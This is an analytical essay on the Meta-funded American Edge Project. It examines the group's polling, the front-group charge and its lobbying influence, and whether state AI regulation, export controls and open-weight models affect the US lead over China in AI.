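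In April 2022 seven former national security officials wrote to several congressional committees asking them to review whether the competition bills would weaken the country's cyber defences. Frances Townsend and Michael Morell signed the letter without mentioning that they sat on AEP's national security board. Morell's spokesman said an earlier press release had disclosed the connection.

### The Ipsos polls and other polls

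AEP commissioned five polls from the market research company Ipsos between October 2020 and September 2021. It has not published their cost. Its first return lists $494,705 for "polling/communications/content", which must include at least one of the polls.

AEP's advisers quoted the results in articles, and AEP put them in newsletter advertisements. The findings included:

- 85 percent of voters agreed that technology companies create products that make life better.
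- 81 percent thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology.
- 87 percent were concerned about countries such as China and Russia gaining a technological advantage over the United States and Europe.
- 94 percent of Americans thought an open and accessible internet was important for government accountability.

Even a strong supporter of AICOA could agree with all four statements. None of them tests AEP's central claim that the bills would make the United States fall behind. The accountability question is particularly odd because it was about holding the government to account, while Congress was debating how to hold technology companies to account.

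AEP titled its September 2021 poll "Voters Want Lawmakers to Focus on Security, Jobs – Not Breaking Up Tech Companies". Many people would put jobs first and still favour breaking them up, and AICOA would not have broken up any company.

Other polls asked more directly about the companies' power. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found in 2020 that 65 percent of likely voters considered the economic power of companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook a problem. In a 2021 poll with Vox, it found that 59 percent supported breaking up Big Tech. The group has its own political views, and these questions did not ask people to consider possible harm to American competitiveness. Still, the results make it hard to accept AEP's claim, based on the Ipsos polls, that policymakers pursuing antitrust changes were "out of touch" with their constituents.

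Public opinion on AI looks even less favourable to AEP. Transformer cited a 2024 poll in which voters of both parties preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. These results suggest that AEP's warnings have not created public demand for faster development. They do not refute its argument, since people can think AI is moving too fast and still worry about China.

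### The charge that AEP is a front

Critics have said since the group became public that AEP makes one company's interests look like the concerns of small businesses, minority groups and security experts. In May 2020 a person familiar with the effort described it to the Post as "fake grass-roots", a remark quoted in Common Dreams' *Amid Growing Antitrust Concerns, Facebook Goes Faceless* (2020). Another person involved later told the Post that the discussions had been about how to "set up a proxy".

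Facebook's own advertisements called for updated rules on privacy, data portability, election interference and liability for users' posts, but left out antitrust. Michelle Kuppersmith, director of the Tech Transparency Project's parent organisation, said in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* that the American Edge Project "allows Facebook to have its cake and eat it too".

Some coverage overstated the campaign's secrecy. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation* described "covert operations", although Facebook had confirmed in 2020 that it was contributing to AEP.

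Kelly replies that AEP has other funders and names Facebook on its website. A better defence is that AEP's partners are real organisations, many older than AEP, and that business owners who rely on Facebook advertising have good reasons to oppose rules that might disrupt it. Trade associations and unions also pay to amplify their supporters.

A trade association's members usually pay for it and elect its leaders, but AEP's coalition members do neither, and some receive money from it. This and the account of people who helped create AEP make "front group" a fair description of it in its first two years, when almost all its known income appears to have come from Facebook. The label is less certain for the AI campaign, because nobody outside the group has established who paid for it.

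*Reporting Live From This Glass House*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticised Campaign for Accountability for keeping its own donors secret. The criticism does little to weaken the findings about AEP, because most of them rest on tax returns and advertising records that anyone can check.

### Meta's super PACs

Meta has since begun spending openly on elections. In August and September 2025 it launched two super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums but must name their donors. One operates in California, and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates friendly to AI in state races elsewhere. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics that year, partly through two newer committees.

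That is more than twice what AEP spent in fiscal 2025. AEP campaigns for and against policies, and its first return reported no political campaign activity, while the super PACs try to decide who holds office. The super PACs' donors can also be looked up, unlike AEP's. A voter may not recognise the American Technology Excellence Project's name in an advertisement, but a reporter can check its donors and find Meta.

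### Whether AEP changed any votes

It is very hard to say how much AEP contributed to the failure of most of the antitrust bills, because the technology companies were fighting them too. Facebook alone spent over $58 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2020 and spring 2023, according to CNBC.

The votes that took place give little evidence that AEP had influence. The Senate Judiciary Committee backed AICOA by a wide margin after months of AEP advertising, and there was no later vote for AEP to sway. AEP may have helped make party leaders reluctant to schedule one, but the Post, CNBC and the Tech Transparency Project identified no lawmaker who changed position because of the group. AEP publicised opposition to the House package from two Democrats, Eric Swalwell and Zoe Lofgren, but both represented districts in or near Silicon Valley and had obvious local reasons to object.

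David Cicilline, who led the House effort, found the campaign counterproductive. He told the Post that he saw AEP's advertisements on television and online all the time. "They're making our point that these platforms have too much power," he said.

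## Whether regulation costs the United States ground to China

AEP is right that China is close behind the United States in AI, but it has much less evidence that domestic rules are letting China catch up. The American policy that has most clearly slowed Chinese developers is also a form of regulation.

### How close China is

The best models that anyone can download now come from Chinese companies, so researchers often measure China's position by how long ago an American company released an equally good model. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored the same on a common index as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better Chinese open model had come out in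 the meantime. Moonshot had also been selling access to Kimi since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from then would shorten the lag at release to 52 days.

Other estimates are mostly longer, especially for cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own in *Open-weight models*, and Barry gives its latest cybersecurity figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate set in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

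| Ability measured | Period | Open models' lag behind the best closed ones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General, best Chinese open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
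| Cybersecurity | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, a writer on China, puts the American labs' lead at six to nine months. All the figures in the table compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer.

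AEP's worry is worth taking seriously because a lead of three to nine months is short. A rule that delayed American developers by half a year could erase most of it.

AEP's own favourite evidence is weaker. Its figure of $1.4 trillion in Chinese spending appears to come from a Bloomberg report of May 2020 on China's plans for "new infrastructure". The sum was an estimate for the six years to 2025, and it included spending by local governments and private companies such as Huawei. It covered 5G networks, cameras and sensors as well as AI software, and the wider programme also included electric-car charging, power lines and intercity railways. AEP was therefore wrong to present the whole sum as spending on AI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, whose tone on China is alarmed throughout, puts the Communist Party's spending on AI research at tens of billions of dollars.

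China files far more AI patents than the United States, as AEP says, but Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase the payments out. The World Intellectual Property Organization reported in 2019 that only about 4 percent of AI patents first filed in China were later filed in another country, against roughly a third of those first filed in the United States. Foreign protection is expensive, so owners usually seek it only for inventions they think valuable. These figures are old, and they understate the value of inventions meant for China's huge home market. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still credits the United States with the higher-impact patents. It also gives China the lead in research publications and citations, and citations would have been better evidence for AEP than patent filings.

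### What sets the gap

The two countries differ most in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so their real share is somewhat higher.

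In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could handle, then worked out which Huawei chips would fill them. They estimated its computing power as equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much.

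Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, lack their American competitors' scale because of US export controls, weaker domestic chips and far less access to capital. Wang adds that American labs earn more and can attract talented researchers, many of them from China, with high pay and plentiful compute. That attraction may be fading, as the Examiner reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Visa policy could plausibly affect that number more than a state AI law would.

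China's clearest advantage is electricity. The United States lacks the dependable and affordable power that sustained AI development needs, according to a recent AEP study cited in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI future requires massive infrastructure investment*. This is one of AEP's better points. Regulation may well be part of the problem, since power plants and transmission lines need permits, but permitting rules are very different from the AI safety and antitrust laws that AEP's advertisements attacked.

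### What the state laws require

Counts of state AI laws vary widely because organisations count different things. For 2025, the legislative tracking firm MultiState found that 145 of more than 1,200 bills became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states. The Future of Privacy Forum looked only at bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and found that about 20 of 210 became law. The larger totals include laws on political deepfakes, the government's own use of AI and study commissions, few of which could slow a company training a new model.

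By the broadest count, perhaps one in seven new laws affected private AI development or use, and even fewer bind the developers competing with China. Kelly complained that New York had introduced 110 AI bills, but the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies because most bills fail.

The two strictest laws for leading developers are also fairly modest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Most of these companies wrote safety plans before the law required them. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the two conflict less than they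 might have.

American developers did not visibly slow down in SB 53's first year. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities and scored above the trend. Anthropic might have moved faster without the law, but there is little sign that the law slowed it much.

AEP's case is stronger for smaller companies. A start-up can't spread its legal costs over billions in revenue, and fifty different sets of duties would cost more to follow than one. The White House made this argument in its March 2026 framework, warning that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American leadership, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost*. Colorado's legislators doubted their own 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems enough to postpone it before it took effect. But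 SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and start-ups below that size are not the companies keeping the United States ahead of Moonshot.

### China's rules for its own developers

China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the United States does in several ways. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under the technical standard for these reviews, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

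China's 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so a lab can train and test a model before most of them apply. Compliance still takes substantial work, and Chinese companies have come within months of the American lead while doing it. This counts against AEP's argument, though it doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, since China might be closer without it. It does suggest that a developer can remain competitive under considerable regulation, and that a shortage of chips is harder to overcome.

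*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) goes much further and argues that the United States could deliberately slow its leading developers without losing to China. In Parrack's view, the advantage that matters is that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, because as AI takes over more of the research, extra compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack considers several ways this could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. Nobody has tried such a slowdown, so the argument is much more speculative than the claim that publishing a safety plan costs little. It also depends heavily on keeping advanced chips from China.

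### Export controls

AEP opposes "unilateral" limits on exports of American AI systems, though it is unclear whether this includes chips. Many people who share its fear of China want tighter controls on chips. Export controls also restrict American companies, because Nvidia loses sales and data centre operators lose customers.

The latest controls cover rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been using them remotely in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

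The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure used in US export rules), or roughly 760 H100 chips, which is under one percent of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

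In the same rule that tightened the chip controls, the government also repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on some model weights. AEP had asked for fewer restrictions of that kind, so it got part of what it wanted.

Moonshot expects the restrictions to hurt. It usually leaves about six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous sources familiar with the matter who said the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas compute. Moonshot may keep some access through licences or smaller contracts.

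Raschka's method gives a rough idea of how a longer interval between releases would affect the lag. If each major Moonshot model arrives 64 days behind the best American one, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the lag just before the next release would be about eight months with six months between releases, or about 14 months with a year between them. Another Chinese company could fill the gap, but the same report found that Z.AI, one of the most likely, had also missed a planned release. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and might slip into 2027.

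No state AI law has a comparable estimate of harm to an American developer.

Opponents of chip controls have serious arguments. Controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Chan describes Beijing trying to localise nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain while Chinese labs learn to do more with less compute. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The consultancy American Global Strategies argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* against "heavy-handed interventions" to slow China. It wants Washington to focus on innovation and on getting other countries to adopt American AI.

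The US government has itself wavered on restricting chip exports to China. In January 2026 it began to consider some of these exports case by case, including Nvidia's H200, after previously presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie.

So far, export controls seem to have held China's chip industry back more than they have helped it. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit the methods it most needs to expand. If they are right, selling China more American chips would relieve its worst shortage.

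### Whether American open models counter China or help it

Recent events support part of AEP's "Trojan horse" argument, that free Chinese models will spread abroad unless American ones compete with them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Open release therefore helps Chinese companies get around their chip shortage, at least for running models, while putting their products into foreign businesses.

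The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind China's Kimi on Raschka's measure. A foreign company that wants the strongest model it can run itself would therefore choose a Chinese one. But the decisions of American companies probably explain the gap better than regulation does. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed because they sell access to them, and even Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

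Publishing American models also helps Chinese developers, sometimes including military ones. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence banned military use, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban once anyone could download the model.

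Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. The spending claim closely resembles AEP's misused figure. Meta's point about the model's age was stronger. The researchers had used a small, old version of Llama and little training data. Today's Chinese open models are far better, so banning American open models now would deny the Chinese army very little.

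The risk is greater for the most advanced models. Chinese developers have trained their own systems on answers from stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic can watch for customers who do this and cut them off. According to The Business Times, their safeguards partly explain Z.AI's delay. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, has published versions of its R1 model built directly on Llama.

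The case for American open models is therefore strongest when they match what China already gives away. Chinese developers can learn little from Ergo that they can't learn from Kimi's weights. Publishing the strongest American model would do more for American influence abroad but would also give Chinese labs several months of progress. AEP avoids this choice with its slogan of leadership in both open and closed models.

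### Meta's own dealings with China

Critics often answer AEP's warnings by pointing to its founding donor, Facebook. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that its executives had repeatedly undermined American national security to win business in China. She said Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015 and had worked with them on censorship tools. She also said Llama had contributed to China's AI progress, including DeepSeek's.

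Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims." It said that Zuckerberg's interest in offering services in China had been public for more than a decade and that the company does not operate its services there today.

Some of the background is well established. The New York Times reported in 2016 that Facebook had developed software to keep posts out of users' feeds in particular places, with China in mind. Facebook never launched its service there, but Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024, or 11 percent of its revenue, from Chinese companies advertising to customers elsewhere. The more serious claims, that briefings harmed national security, rest largely on Wynn-Williams's account. As a former employee, she could know such things, but she had just published a memoir critical of the company and was in a legal dispute with it over the book.

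The allegations, even if all true, would not show that AEP is wrong about regulation. Meta could have courted Beijing for years and still be right that a particular law would slow American developers. Who paid for the advertisement doesn't affect the cost of SB 53 or the number of chips in Inner Mongolia.

The sponsor's motives matter more when readers have to take AEP's word for a claim, such as the $1.4 trillion figure, or when AEP chooses which dangers to publicise. AEP has warned at length about Chinese technology spreading through the world's networks, but it does not call for any limit on the advertising that American platforms sell to Chinese companies.
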